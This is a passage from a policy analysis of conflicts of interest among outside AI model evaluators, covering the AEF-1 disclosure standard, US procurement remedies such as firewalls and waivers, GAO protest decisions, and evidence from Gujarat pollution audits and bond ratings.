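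Bak-Coleman's link for this example leads to the disclosures in METR's own report, so METR appears to have revealed the talks itself, which weakens any suggestion that it hid them. The disclosure also supports Bak-Coleman's criticism of the checklist, because METR had to go beyond the employment question to tell readers something important. A less careful evaluator could give the same "No" and disclose nothing else.

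Evaluators' past work for developers raises a similar problem. Bak-Coleman cites Luke Hewitt, who consulted for OpenAI on AI persuasion risks and is listed as a contributor in its GPT-4o system card. Hewitt later co-wrote a Transluce report on mental health that evaluated GPT-4o. Another example is Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI for METR and is credited in METR's May 2026 *Frontier Risk Report*, which evaluated OpenAI. His previous job does not appear in that report's AEF-1 checklist.

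METR had disclosed that job in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), which described Cunningham as "most recently a data scientist at OpenAI." But to learn this, a reader of the risk report would have had to find a staffing announcement from six months earlier. Information about a conflict is much more useful in the document the conflict might have affected.

Scientific journals solve this with a look-back period. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* counts competing interests from the 48 months before an author submits a paper. The Department of Energy's 12-month period serves the same purpose for contracts. AEF-1's employment question has no such period, and adding one would be a small burden on evaluators. They could still hire people from AI companies, who are often better at the work because of their inside knowledge, as long as they told readers where those people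 had worked.

Bak-Coleman claims only that no specific prompt in AEF-1's checklist would catch conflicts such as a pending job offer, which is narrower than the headline charge of "glaring loopholes." AEF-1's supporters can reply that the general duty in section 2.4 already covers these cases, since a pending job offer is plainly a potential conflict. But people tend to answer the questions they are asked, so the Forum should ask about job talks if it wants evaluators to report them.

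An agency's conflict clause may not cover an evaluator's employee who is negotiating for a job, because that conflict is personal, not organizational. The FAR's rules on the personal conflicts of contractors' employees apply to those who help an agency with its purchasing, not to those who test models. An agency that wants to know about job negotiations has to ask for that information in the contract.

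### A competitor's stake in the evaluator

Section 2.2 bars control by the developer under evaluation but does not mention control by that developer's rivals. As Bak-Coleman points out, the section would allow OpenAI to financially control an evaluator that assessed Anthropic. The evaluator would have to disclose any equity stake that OpenAI held, but it could still do the assessment.

A milder version of this could arise at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that Goodfire would be one of the outside organizations assessing it from within. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire's $50 million funding round in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds its stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it to comply with AEF-1. The public announcements don't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and an investor with a small stake usually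 has little.

It isn't clear how Anthropic's investment affects Goodfire's incentives. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and could gain from an unflattering report on it, but as a Goodfire shareholder it would also benefit if Goodfire kept OpenAI as a customer. Even if Goodfire ignored both considerations, it would see confidential information about a competitor of one of its investors, so OpenAI has at least as much reason as the public to want the terms of Anthropic's investment made clear.

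The Forum's September letter is stricter than section 2.2 on this point. The Forum opposes ownership or governance of these evaluators by "frontier AI companies" in general, not only by the company under assessment, but it doesn't specify whether a small stake counts as ownership. Anthropic's criteria don't resolve the Goodfire case, in which a rival developer bought shares in the evaluator, because they address evaluators that own shares in the developer.

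Bak-Coleman suggests a model from medicine. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology treat a panelist's tie to a company as relevant if the company makes a product that competes with one under discussion. The panelist may join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations. An AI assessment could work similarly. For example, Goodfire could contribute technical findings about OpenAI's models, while organizations in which no OpenAI rival holds a stake wrote the overall conclusion about risk.

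If CAISI hired Goodfire to evaluate OpenAI's models, the contracting officer would need to know about Goodfire's ties to both OpenAI and Anthropic. A disclosure limited to Goodfire's clients would include OpenAI but might omit Anthropic, which may be only an investor. The 2025 proposed rule would let the officer ask about both, because it includes the power to name "industry relationships."

### Family, future access and donors

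Bak-Coleman uses an invented case to illustrate several other gaps. The founder of an AI company gives his shares to his sister, who still works there, and leaves to start an evaluation group. The charity that funds the group belongs to their father, who also invested in the company. While the founder is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job there. He also fears that he won't be invited back if the evaluation is critical. Bak-Coleman says that none of the specific questions in AEF-1's checklist would catch these conflicts.

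The standard covers shares owned directly by a spouse, an equivalent partner or a dependent, but not a sister's shares or job. The Forum could fix this fairly simply by extending the question to close relatives who work for the developer or own a significant part of it. The question would need a limit, because an evaluator can't reasonably know the finances of every friend and former colleague.

Future access is much harder to address through disclosure. Nearly every evaluator that wants to examine unreleased models hopes the developer will invite it back, so disclosing that hope would tell readers little about any particular report. Reducing the developer's power to punish criticism would be more useful. The Forum's letter proposes protection against retaliatory lawsuits and funding that continues after unflattering findings. But a developer could still decline to invite an evaluator back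 and give some other reason. A contract that guarantees access to the next two or three models would give the evaluator more security.

Donors matter most for nonprofits that refuse fees from developers. A nonprofit might depend on a foundation whose founder owns a large stake in an AI company. Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 does not require the nonprofit to disclose that stake. An agency's clause might not require it either, since a donor with no control over an evaluator is not normally its affiliate. An evaluator may not know what its donors own, but it could ask its largest donors and publish their answers.

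#### Whether the whole field is too close to the industry

In an earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), Bak-Coleman argued more broadly that many of the Forum's 12 members have received money from charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with available resources. Some of the billionaires behind those charities have also invested in AI companies, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. For instance, Page Hedley advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and worked for the charity Longview Philanthropy before becoming chief executive of the Forum member Guidelight.

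Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if BP and Shell were the companies, a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" provided the money, and the evaluators were called "Cleaner Futures." He also applies a test from METR's conflict policy, which requires staff to write down the details of any potential conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have "materially less trust in the assessment."

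This is a fair test, but Bak-Coleman treats quite different relationships alike. A person who left OpenAI years ago and owns no shares has less reason to favor the company than someone negotiating for a job there. A donor with a large stake may have no say in what an evaluator publishes. His chart shows that these connections exist but doesn't show that they have changed any findings, and he acknowledges that it isn't exhaustive. He anticipates the reply that some donors have given away their shares and some former employees have sold theirs, and answers that he is concerned with the structure and whether the public will see it as legitimate.

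That concern calls for a different standard from the one in procurement law. A contracting officer needs hard facts to exclude a bidder, and a chain of donors and former colleagues would rarely be enough. Someone deciding how far to trust a report can reasonably consider weaker ties. Evaluators lose little by disclosing a relationship that turns out to be harmless, so it makes sense for them to publicly disclose even ties that would not justify exclusion.

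Some people involved in the Forum contacted Bak-Coleman after the first post and pointed to AEF-1 as their answer. He published the second post, about the standard's gaps, on 3 December 2026.

### What remains hidden

The table shows what a US agency can learn from an evaluator it hires and what the public can learn. The agency column applies when the agency uses a procurement contract with a conflict-of-interest clause.

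| Information | What the agency sees | What the public sees | What both may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer clients | Clients that the evaluator reports under the clause | Clients that evaluators or developers choose to name | Work that the evaluator considers irrelevant or has promised to keep secret |
| Payments and other benefits | Details that the officer requests | Sometimes whether the developer paid or gave free access, but seldom the price | Informal talks about future work |
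| Staff ties | Little, unless the contract asks about personal conflicts | Current jobs with the developer or its direct competitors, if the evaluator follows AEF-1 | Recent jobs, pending offers and relatives' jobs that nobody volunteers |
| Competitors' stakes | Stakes that the evaluator considers relevant or the officer asks about | Stakes in AEF-1 disclosures or funding announcements | An investor's informal influence |
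| Donors' holdings | Probably nothing, unless the officer asks | Donors' names, if the evaluator publishes them | Donors' investments in AI companies |
| Evidence from a developer's private assessment | Whatever the developer shares with the agency | The report that remains after redactions | Redacted evidence that the developer does not share |

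## Firewalls, mitigation plans, exclusion and waiver

Once an evaluator has told an agency about its developer clients, the contracting officer has to decide whether to hire the evaluator and on what terms. Subpart 9.5 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation doesn't define "avoid," "neutralize" or "mitigate," and it doesn't mention firewalls. Most of the detail comes from GAO's bid protest decisions. The 2025 proposed rule would describe each remedy separately and add a new one, accepting some remaining risk.

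| Remedy | Conflicts it suits | Subpart 9.5 now | 2025 proposed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the work | All three kinds | Allowed, with little guidance | Suggests less subjective tasks and advice from several contractors |
| Excluding a bidder | All three kinds | Allowed if the agency cannot avoid or mitigate the conflict | Required for an unfair advantage that nothing can mitigate; a last resort for impaired objectivity |
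| Limiting future contracts | Biased ground rules, and bias from the hope of later work | The normal remedy, for a fixed and reasonable term | Adds a standard clause that also binds affiliates |
| Mitigation | Unequal access to information and some impaired objectivity | Allowed, with no standard plan | Makes the approved plan part of the contract |
| Accepting the remaining risk | Impaired objectivity only | No such option short of a waiver | Allowed if the benefit outweighs a manageable risk |
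| Waiver | All three kinds | Needs a written request and senior approval | Also needs an explanation of why other methods won't work |

### Changing the work or excluding the evaluator

An agency can sometimes avoid a conflict by contracting for work that requires less judgment from the evaluator. For example, CAISI could pay an evaluator to run 500 multiple-choice questions with a fixed prompt and a set number of attempts, and have its own staff interpret the scores. But CAISI would then lose much of the expert judgment it hires evaluators for.

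The agency could instead hire two evaluators to test the same model separately. If they disagreed, agency staff could read the model's answers to find out why. This costs more, and it is a weak check if both evaluators depend on the same developer, which could easily happen in a field with so few specialists.

Exclusion removes the conflict completely. Under Subpart 9.5, the contracting officer must first give the bidder reasons and a reasonable chance to respond. Under the 2025 proposed rule in the Federal Register, an officer excluding a bidder for impaired objectivity would also first have to find in writing that milder measures would not protect the government.

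GAO often upholds exclusions. PubKGroup summarizes one example, *WSP USA*, a dispute over emergency generators. A company's existing contract required it to maintain both its own equipment and a competitor's, and gave it information from the Federal Emergency Management Agency that other bidders lacked. The agency excluded the company from a new competition, and GAO denied its protest.

Exclusion can deprive a government of useful AI evaluators. A ban on every evaluator with a developer client would have kept SecureBio out of NIST's biology work.

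### Limits on later work

Subpart 9.5 treats a restriction on future contracts as the usual way to resolve a significant conflict. The contract must state what the contractor may not do and when the restriction ends, either on a set date or after an identifiable event. For example, if an evaluator writes the specification for a cyber test, CAISI could bar it from running the test until CAISI has awarded the first contract to run it. The evaluator would then have little to gain by writing the specification to favor its own product.

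A ban on federal contracts does not affect the evaluator's private clients. But Subpart 9.5 also allows "some other restraint," so a contracting officer could bar the evaluator from taking new work from a developer while it tests that developer's model and for six months afterward. The subpart's licensing example includes a similar restriction, which bars a contractor from consulting for license applicants.

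The proposed standard clause has blanks for the forbidden work and the end date. An officer who wanted to restrict private testing would have to write that restriction in clearly. The ban could last only as long as necessary to neutralize the conflict, which protects evaluators from open-ended restrictions. But even a short ban could be too much for a small evaluator. If accepting one government contract meant a year without work from any large developer, many evaluators would turn the contract down.

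### What a firewall can stop

The 2025 proposed rule defines a firewall as "a barrier against the unauthorized flow of information." It lists several possible parts, which an evaluator might put in place as follows:

- separate teams for the agency and the developer, with different managers
- separate premises, or at least rooms that the other team cannot enter
- separate computer systems, with logs of who opens the test questions and results
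- separate pay arrangements, so that nobody's bonus depends on the other team's client
- nondisclosure agreements signed by each employee and by the organization

Firewalls can prevent unequal access to information. If the staff who write an evaluator's bids cannot see CAISI's plans for next year, they can't use those plans to win the next contract. Firewalls can also keep CAISI's private test questions from the evaluator's staff who do work for developers.

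A firewall has to be in place before a contractor receives nonpublic information. GAO (2001) sustained a protest in *Johnson Controls* because a subcontractor had no meaningful procedures to separate employees who held such information from those preparing the bid. In *L-3*, the Air Force did not receive drafts of the plans for protecting information until the contractors had finished the work, and GAO did not accept that the plans had prevented a conflict. PubKGroup reports that in a case involving Deloitte, a contracting officer relied on a proposed firewall, but GAO found no evidence in the record that anyone had set it up.

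Separating a person from a purchase early can help defeat a conflict-of-interest protest. In a case PubKGroup describes, the protester claimed that a person with two jobs could have passed information to the winning bidder. GAO rejected the claim because the person had stepped aside before the agency began planning the purchase and never had access to the material for judging bids.

If someone has already breached a firewall, the 2025 proposal would have the officer consider other methods, such as giving every bidder the same information.

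### Why a firewall doesn't make an evaluator impartial

A firewall controls what employees know but doesn't change who pays their employer, a difference that GAO's *Nortel Government Solutions, Inc* (2008) explains. In that case, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) chose the technology company SRA to run its computer systems. SRA already had a separate contract to engineer the agency's main system, so in the new job it would comment on its own designs. It offered to assign the two jobs to separate teams if the agency thought this necessary.

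GAO sustained a rival's protest, calling a firewall "virtually irrelevant" to impaired objectivity because both teams would still work for SRA and have a reason to benefit it. The same reasoning applies to AI testing. An employee who tests a model for CAISI doesn't need to see the evaluator's contract with the developer to know that the developer provides a large share of the evaluator's revenue.

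GAO's *Cognosante, LLC* (2012) concerned a company that audited claims under Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. North Dakota paid Cognosante a percentage of any overpayments it found. The company also sought a federal order for similar work in 11 states, including North Dakota, that would reimburse its costs and add a fee for good performance. Federal officials feared it would steer the most valuable audits to the state contract.

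Cognosante argued that a firewall would prevent this unless its two teams actively colluded. GAO accepted that a firewall would make such behavior harder, but it upheld the exclusion because the company would still decide where to put its resources. An evaluator could face a similar choice if it had a single order from an agency and a developer that paid for a new test with every release. It might assign its best virologist to the developer without anyone passing on a secret.

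A promise of recusal can also fail to resolve a conflict. In GAO's *Leidos, Inc* (2019), a subcontractor advised the Air Force on its technology strategy and was also part of Leidos's bid to provide cloud computing. The subcontractor offered a firewall and said it would recuse itself if the Air Force sought its advice on the cloud program. The Air Force excluded Leidos, and GAO upheld the decision. Officials needed the subcontractor's advice on every part of the strategy, the subcontractor could not recuse itself on its own authority, and it was unclear who would replace it.

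Firewalls don't mitigate conflicts from biased ground rules either, according to a GAO decision described in Washington Technology's *IBM on losing end of bid protest* (2015). IBM's subcontractor on a Defense Logistics Agency purchase, Booz Allen, had an employee who could have influenced the ground rules, and GAO upheld IBM's exclusion. IBM argued during the protest that the employee had not known Booz Allen planned to compete, but neither company had told the contracting officer this during the agency's investigation.

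An agency can choose a remedy for the wrong type of conflict. In the *Castro* case over accounting work for the Federal Election Commission, GAO observed that the firewall and other measures seemed to address unequal access to information, while the protester had complained of impaired objectivity, according to Inside Government Contracts.

The 2025 proposal reflects these decisions. If impaired objectivity posed a significant risk to the agency's work, officers "should not accept" a firewall as the only mitigation. An evaluator could cite its compliance with a professional standard such as AEF-1 in a bid, but it would still need to explain how it would address the particular conflict.

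### Giving the conflicted work to someone else

GAO has been more willing to accept a firewall between two organizations. In *Alion Science & Technology Corporation* (2006), a defense agency wanted advice on the military's use of radio frequencies. It awarded the contract to ITT, which sold equipment that used those frequencies, as did ITT's competitors. GAO had sustained an earlier protest in January 2006 because the agency had not properly examined ITT's products, competitors and customers.

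The agency then studied those interests and a full year of projects under the previous contract, and raised its estimate of the share of work that could create conflicts from at most 15 percent to nearly a third. ITT planned to give this work to subcontractors and set up firewalls between them and itself. The agency checked that the subcontractors had the right skills and that using them would barely affect cost or quality. GAO denied the protest that followed in June 2006.

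The agency could divide this contract into separate orders, and it would check each order for conflicts instead of relying on ITT to report them. GAO said the agency had to do these checks itself. A similar arrangement would suit an AI testing contract in which each order covered one model, but it would be much less suitable for a contract that required a single judgment about the whole industry.

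Under the 2025 proposal, a substitute reduces the risk only if controls prevent the conflicted organization from influencing the substitute's work. In an AI test, the substitute should choose its own attacks on the safeguards, grade the answers and send its findings directly to the agency. The agency should also control the substitute's payment or replacement. Otherwise, the substitute might want to please the evaluator that hired it, and that evaluator might want to please the developer. The officer also has to check the substitute's own clients.

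#### Plans that miss part of the problem

GAO's *A Square Group, LLC* (2024) shows that a mitigation plan can sound adequate but miss a conflict that is visible in the staffing chart. The winning bidder, Cogent, proposed a subcontractor that already produced health insurance data for the agency, and the new contract involved checking that data. Cogent promised to keep the subcontractor's staff from checking payment data, but it said nothing about enrollment data, and it had named one of the subcontractor's employees to lead the enrollment checks.

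Cogent's bid also assigned several of the subcontractor's employees to payment checks that were off limits to them under the plan. GAO faulted the agency for not considering how the firewall would affect the work. An evaluator that recused three of its five virologists might resolve a conflict on paper but have too few people left to do the test. A contracting officer therefore has to judge the plan and the proposed team together.

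#### When agency oversight is enough

Agencies often argue that a contractor's bias won't matter because officials make the final decision. The DEA made this argument in *Nortel*, but neither it nor SRA had explained how officials would check SRA's advice. GAO was also unpersuaded by the DEA's claim that the reviews would take only 2 percent of the contractor's time. An agency witness had put the figure at 10 to 15 percent, and even a small task can be important to an agency's mission.

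Detailed government oversight can change the outcome of a conflict-of-interest protest. In a 2025 protest by Lockheed Martin over an Air Force command system, the agency admitted that another bidder's existing contract might affect that bidder's objectivity, according to PubKGroup's *Protester Claimed Another Offeror Had an Impaired Objectivity OCI*. But GAO accepted that the agency's later review of the work would mitigate the problem. Inside Government Contracts contrasts this case with *Safal Partners* (2019), in which the agency had merely asserted that it would stay in control. In Lockheed's case, the record described how officials would exercise independent judgment, and the agency had changed its approach to the purchase because of the conflict.

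CAISI would have a stronger case if its mitigation plan required two of its own biologists to regrade a fifth of the answers without knowing which model produced them. Promising to "review" the evaluator's report would add little.

These decisions don't give officers a simple formula, because when GAO upholds the rejection of a mitigation plan, it decides only that the rejection was reasonable. Another officer might have been entitled to accept the same plan. Courts also defer to officers. *Cognosante* cites a 2009 appeals court ruling, *Axiom*, which held that judges should overturn an officer's decision on a conflict only if it is "arbitrary and capricious."

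### Accepting the risk or waiving the rule

When mitigation reduces a conflict but doesn't remove it, the officer has to either find the mitigation adequate, exclude the bidder or ask for a waiver under Subpart 9.5. The 2025 proposal would let the officer accept some impaired objectivity if the benefit of hiring the contractor outweighed the risk and the risk was manageable, either because little of it remained after mitigation or because the agency had enough oversight. The officer would record the reasons.

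The officer could never accept the risk of an unfair competitive advantage in this way. The distinction makes sense because biased advice mainly harms the agency that chose to buy it, while an unfair competition harms bidders who had no say. This reasoning is less convincing when an agency tests AI for public safety. If CAISI accepted a biased assessment and missed a dangerous capability, much of the harm could fall on people who knew nothing about the contract.

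A waiver lets an agency award a contract despite an unresolved conflict of any kind. Currently, the request must be in writing and describe the extent of the conflict, and the agency head or a designee must find that applying the rule would not be in the government's interest. The designee must rank no lower than the head of a contracting activity, a senior purchasing official. The Energy Department's *909.503 Waiver* delegates the power to that level. The 2025 proposal would also forbid waivers for whole classes of contracts.

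A rival has little chance of overturning a waiver. Wifcon, a website about federal contracting, quotes GAO's position that it checks only whether the waiver is in writing, describes the extent of the conflict and has the right official's approval.

An agency might reasonably grant a waiver if it needed an urgent test and the only evaluator with the right laboratory worked for the developer. The evaluator would still have a reason to favor its client, so the agency should keep whatever safeguards it could and disclose the conflict to anyone who relied on the results.

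### A hypothetical mitigation plan

Suppose a nonprofit evaluator has 40 employees and annual revenue of $8 million. Developer A provides $2.4 million of that, or 30 percent, for testing models before release. CAISI invites bids for a $900,000 contract to test whether models from Developers A, B and C could help someone make a biological weapon, and to compare the three. Six of the nonprofit's employees can judge the models' virology answers, and four of them worked for Developer A in the past year.

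The most obvious conflict is impaired objectivity in testing A's model, because the nonprofit could lose its largest client over a bad result. It might also have to contradict its own earlier report on that model. Its judgment of B's and C's models may also be biased, since a harsh assessment of either could help A.

Through the contract, the nonprofit would also get CAISI's private questions and B's and C's confidential information, all of which would be useful to A. If CAISI asked for recommendations on next year's tests, the nonprofit's advice could bias the ground rules for a contract it might want to win.

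#### Main terms

The nonprofit might offer CAISI a plan with these terms:

- The nonprofit will not test Developer A's model, grade its answers or compare it with the other models.
- A named university laboratory with no income from any of the three developers will do that work for a fixed price. It will report directly to CAISI, and the nonprofit may not replace it or withhold its payment without CAISI's approval.
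- The employees who test B's and C's models will not work for A during the contract or for six months afterward. They will have separate workspace and files, sign nondisclosure agreements, and report to a manager whose pay does not depend on income from A.
- CAISI will pay a fixed fee. The nonprofit will not accept any payment from A, B or C that depends on a test result.
- CAISI will receive every prompt, answer and grade within two days of each test, including failed runs, before the nonprofit writes its conclusions.
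- The nonprofit will tell CAISI within five days if it begins negotiating new work with any of the three developers, and will not sign a contract until CAISI has responded.
- The nonprofit will not compete for any later testing contract whose requirements it helped to write, until CAISI has made the first award.

These terms deal fairly well with the flow of information and the test of A's model. Fixed fees remove any direct reward for a favorable result, but the nonprofit would still want A's business next year.

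#### What risk remains

The comparison is the hardest part to fix. If the nonprofit wrote the questions or the grading rules for all three models, it could influence A's score without testing A's model. CAISI or the university laboratory should therefore write them. The laboratory should also regrade a sample of the answers from B's and C's models with the developers' names removed, although an experienced grader may recognize a model by its style.

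CAISI could then reasonably ask why it shouldn't hire the laboratory to do everything. The nonprofit would need to show an advantage over the laboratory, such as specialized equipment or more experience with B's and C's type of model.

The nonprofit's case is more like *Leidos*, in which the agency needed advice across its whole program, than like *Alion*. As ITT did in *Alion*, the nonprofit would give about a third of the testing to someone else. But the agency in *Alion* could divide the work into separate orders, while CAISI wants a comparison in which each result affects the others.

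Under the present rule, an officer could defend approving the plan if CAISI had biologists who would check the nonprofit's grades and someone else made the comparison. Without those safeguards, the officer would do better to exclude the nonprofit or give it a smaller job. The 2025 proposal would let the officer openly accept the remaining risk, but it also warns that there may be no adequate mitigation for a contractor with significant financial ties to the industry concerned.

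#### Why a small staff is harder to separate

Four of the nonprofit's six virology specialists have recently worked for A. The other two would have to grade all the answers from two models, with nobody to replace them if one fell ill or resigned. The nonprofit could move a third specialist from A's account, but that person would already know A's methods and might expect to return to A's projects.

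Managers and computer systems are also difficult to separate, because a 40-person organization probably has one executive director, one finance officer and one network. Even with a separate bonus scheme, the director would approve both budgets knowing that 12 of the 40 employees would lose their jobs if A left and staffing fell in proportion to revenue.

Separation would be more practical for a consulting firm with 60 biologists, which could assign one group to CAISI and another to A, in different offices and under different managers. The firm would also depend much less on A. If its revenue were $5 billion, A's $2.4 million would be less than 0.05 percent of it. But the firm might also sell A other services, and the partner in charge of A's account might care a great deal about keeping that account. GAO's objection in *Nortel* would still apply, because both teams would have a reason to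 benefit the same organization.

The nonprofit would also find the paperwork harder. The 2025 proposal estimated that contractors with mitigation plans would report on them about three times a year and spend half an hour on each report. That seems low for this plan, which requires someone to track new business, computer access and the movements of individual staff.

### Enforcement after award

A mitigation plan needs regular checks. CAISI could ask for monthly staff lists and access logs, compare them with the plan, and interview the university laboratory without the nonprofit present. The 2025 proposal's standard clause would require the nonprofit to report any breach, say how it would prevent another, and propose an updated plan within 30 days of a relevant change in its ownership, management, subcontractors or contract duties. If the two sides couldn't agree on a correction, the contracting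 officer could order one within the terms of the contract.

Some conflicts cannot be adequately corrected. If Developer A bought the nonprofit halfway through the contract, for example, separating the nonprofit's teams would not make it independent. The proposed disclosure clause would let CAISI end the contract if the nonprofit reported a conflict that the agency could not acceptably resolve. Even without that clause, federal contracts generally let the government stop work for its own convenience and pay for the work already done. An agency can also end a contract for default if the contractor has seriously broken its terms, which is worse for the contractor's finances and reputation.

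#### Bid protests

A losing bidder can challenge the agency's decision to accept a mitigation plan. If the protest succeeds, GAO usually recommends that the agency reconsider the conflict, and in *Nortel* it expected the DEA to reopen talks with both bidders. An evaluator can therefore lose an award because officials failed to explain why they trusted its plan. That risk gives evaluators a reason to submit a detailed plan early, even if the contracting officer seems satisfied with less.

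Protests are less useful for policing a contract already under way. GAO generally leaves disputes about performance to the agency and the contractor, so a rival couldn't normally protest because an evaluator had broken its firewall six months after the award. Protests about orders under some larger contracts are also limited. As *Leidos* notes, GAO can hear them under certain civilian agency contracts when the orders are worth more than $10 million, but many AI testing orders are far smaller.

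#### False Claims Act liability

The False Claims Act lets the government recover three times its losses, plus penalties, from anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. Whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money, so an evaluator's employee could start a case.

An evaluator might risk liability if it billed CAISI while hiding a developer contract it had promised to report, or while falsely certifying that its two teams were separate. An undisclosed conflict does not automatically make an invoice false. The Supreme Court also held in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) that a broken requirement must be material to the government's decision to pay. If CAISI knew about the developer contract and kept paying, that would be strong evidence that the contract was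 not material.

The government brought a similar case against Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC), which had advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on rules for recycling radioactive materials. The government said SAIC had concealed relationships with organizations that had an interest in those rules. A jury found SAIC liable for breach of contract and under the False Claims Act.

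In 2010, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the finding of breach but threw out the False Claims Act verdict. It agreed that a contractor could be liable for requesting payment while knowingly failing to disclose that it had violated an important conflict-of-interest requirement. But it rejected the verdict because the trial judge had let the jury combine what different employees knew, even if no single employee knew enough to realize that the claims were false. The government would find that knowledge easier to prove against a small evaluator, where the same director may sign both the developer's contract and the government's invoice.

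## Evidence on whether clients influence evaluators

Conflict-of-interest rules assume that an organization tends to favor a client it depends on. How strict the rules should be depends partly on how often clients influence findings, and there is very little evidence on this for AI evaluators. Researchers have mapped who funds the evaluators, but that doesn't show whether the funding changes their results. The best tests come from research on factory pollution and bond ratings.

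### Who funds the tests in system cards

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, lists every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards and matches each one to its evaluator and the evaluator's funders. Of the 519 evaluations mapped, 68 percent were internal, which leaves about 166 others, or roughly two per system card.

There were few outside evaluators, and the same ones appeared in several developers' cards. Some received money from developers whose models they helped evaluate. Funding came repeatedly from a small set of charities, companies and governments, and was significantly more concentrated than would be expected by chance.

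The concentration of evaluators' funding among the same foundations is weak evidence of influence. Few foundations want to pay for AI tests, so the same names would probably recur even if no funder ever tried to affect a result. However, several evaluators could run short of money at once if one funder withdrew.

The researchers acknowledge that they could map only what evaluators and funders disclose. Their method also depends on what developers put in system cards, so the study would miss any test that a developer commissioned but left out of the card, perhaps because the result was embarrassing.

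The study measures financial ties, not bias. To detect bias, researchers would have to compare paid and unpaid evaluators that tested the same model with the same access. A single frank report, such as SecureBio's on GPT-5.5, can't replace that comparison.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to submit a yearly audit by a private firm that the factory chooses and pays. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the factory and the regulator. On paper, the system had three safeguards: audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and an auditor that filed false reports could lose its certificate.

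Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were therefore probably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different system. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly chose about half of these plants for a new system with four parts, which ran in 2009 and 2010:

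- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the colleges' received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

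The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges made surprise visits to a sample of those plants too, so the researchers could measure false reporting under both systems.

#### What the auditors did

False reports were common where plants chose their auditors. Auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for suspended particles, an air pollutant, but 59 percent of the colleges' readings exceeded it. Auditors placed 73 percent of their readings in a narrow band just below the limit, compared with 19 percent of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

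The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent, but didn't end them. Auditors under the new system still reported 39 percent of their particle readings as just below the limit, while the colleges found only 14 percent in that range.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 in the second year. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's readings under the two systems and found that they were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants in the new system. The change therefore did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

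The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, cut their emissions. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed.

#### What the experiment leaves open

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each part contributed. They have some evidence on accuracy pay, because reported pollution rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when it began. But accuracy pay began at the same time for every plant in the new system, so this before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence than the main experiment.

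Two years may also have been too short for auditors to find ways around the checks, for example by colluding with the colleges. The researchers estimate the cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at about $7,300, but call these figures "far from definitive."

### Bond ratings and inside information

An AI evaluator with a public reputation to protect might behave better than a little-known audit firm in Gujarat. Credit rating agencies are a closer comparison in this respect, because there are few of them, investors know their names, and their ratings are worth little if nobody trusts them.

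In 1974, the rating agency Standard & Poor's (S&P) stopped charging investors for bond ratings and began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Its rival Moody's had made the same switch four years earlier. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while S&P still charged investors, and rose to match them after it switched. The increase occurred only for bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality, where S&P had more reason to please the issuer.

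A later study, *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014), offers a more favorable explanation. An agency under contract with an issuer can get better access to private information, so its higher ratings may also be better informed. The study found that issuer-paid agencies became more accurate and timely at predicting defaults relative to investor-paid agencies.

SecureBio was able to examine GPT-5.5 with its biological filter switched off because OpenAI arranged it. An evaluator with that access may produce a more accurate report than an outsider but also have more reason to soften it. A rule that kept every evaluator away from developers might therefore reduce both bias and accuracy.

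### What carries over to AI testing

The most important similarity between Gujarat's old system and a private AI evaluation is that the organization being examined chooses the examiner, pays it and can decline to rehire it. In both, outsiders also have trouble telling a careful report from a careless one. Other features of the experiment are harder to copy.

Pollution readings are easier to check than some AI evaluations. Two technicians with the same equipment should get similar readings from the same chimney, and the law sets a limit for each pollutant. A second evaluator can also rerun an automated test of an AI model if they have the same model version and settings. But two virologists may honestly disagree about whether a model's answer would help an attacker, so their disagreement doesn't show that either was biased.

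A checker also needs access. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, most outside evaluations so far have not included access to developers' live internal systems. If a developer gives one team this access, a checker without it can verify only part of that team's work.

Random assignment is also harder when there are few evaluators. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, while *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a small number of specialized private evaluators, often focused on particular risks. If only three could do a biology test and one had helped design the model, the random draw would be between the other two.

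The fall in pollution in the Gujarat experiment is the result least likely to carry over to AI evaluation. Gujarat's regulator could shut off a plant's electricity, and in the year before the experiment it had disconnected utilities at about 10 percent of the plants. CAISI can't stop a developer from selling a model, so an honest report would affect the developer only through customers, public pressure or some other agency.

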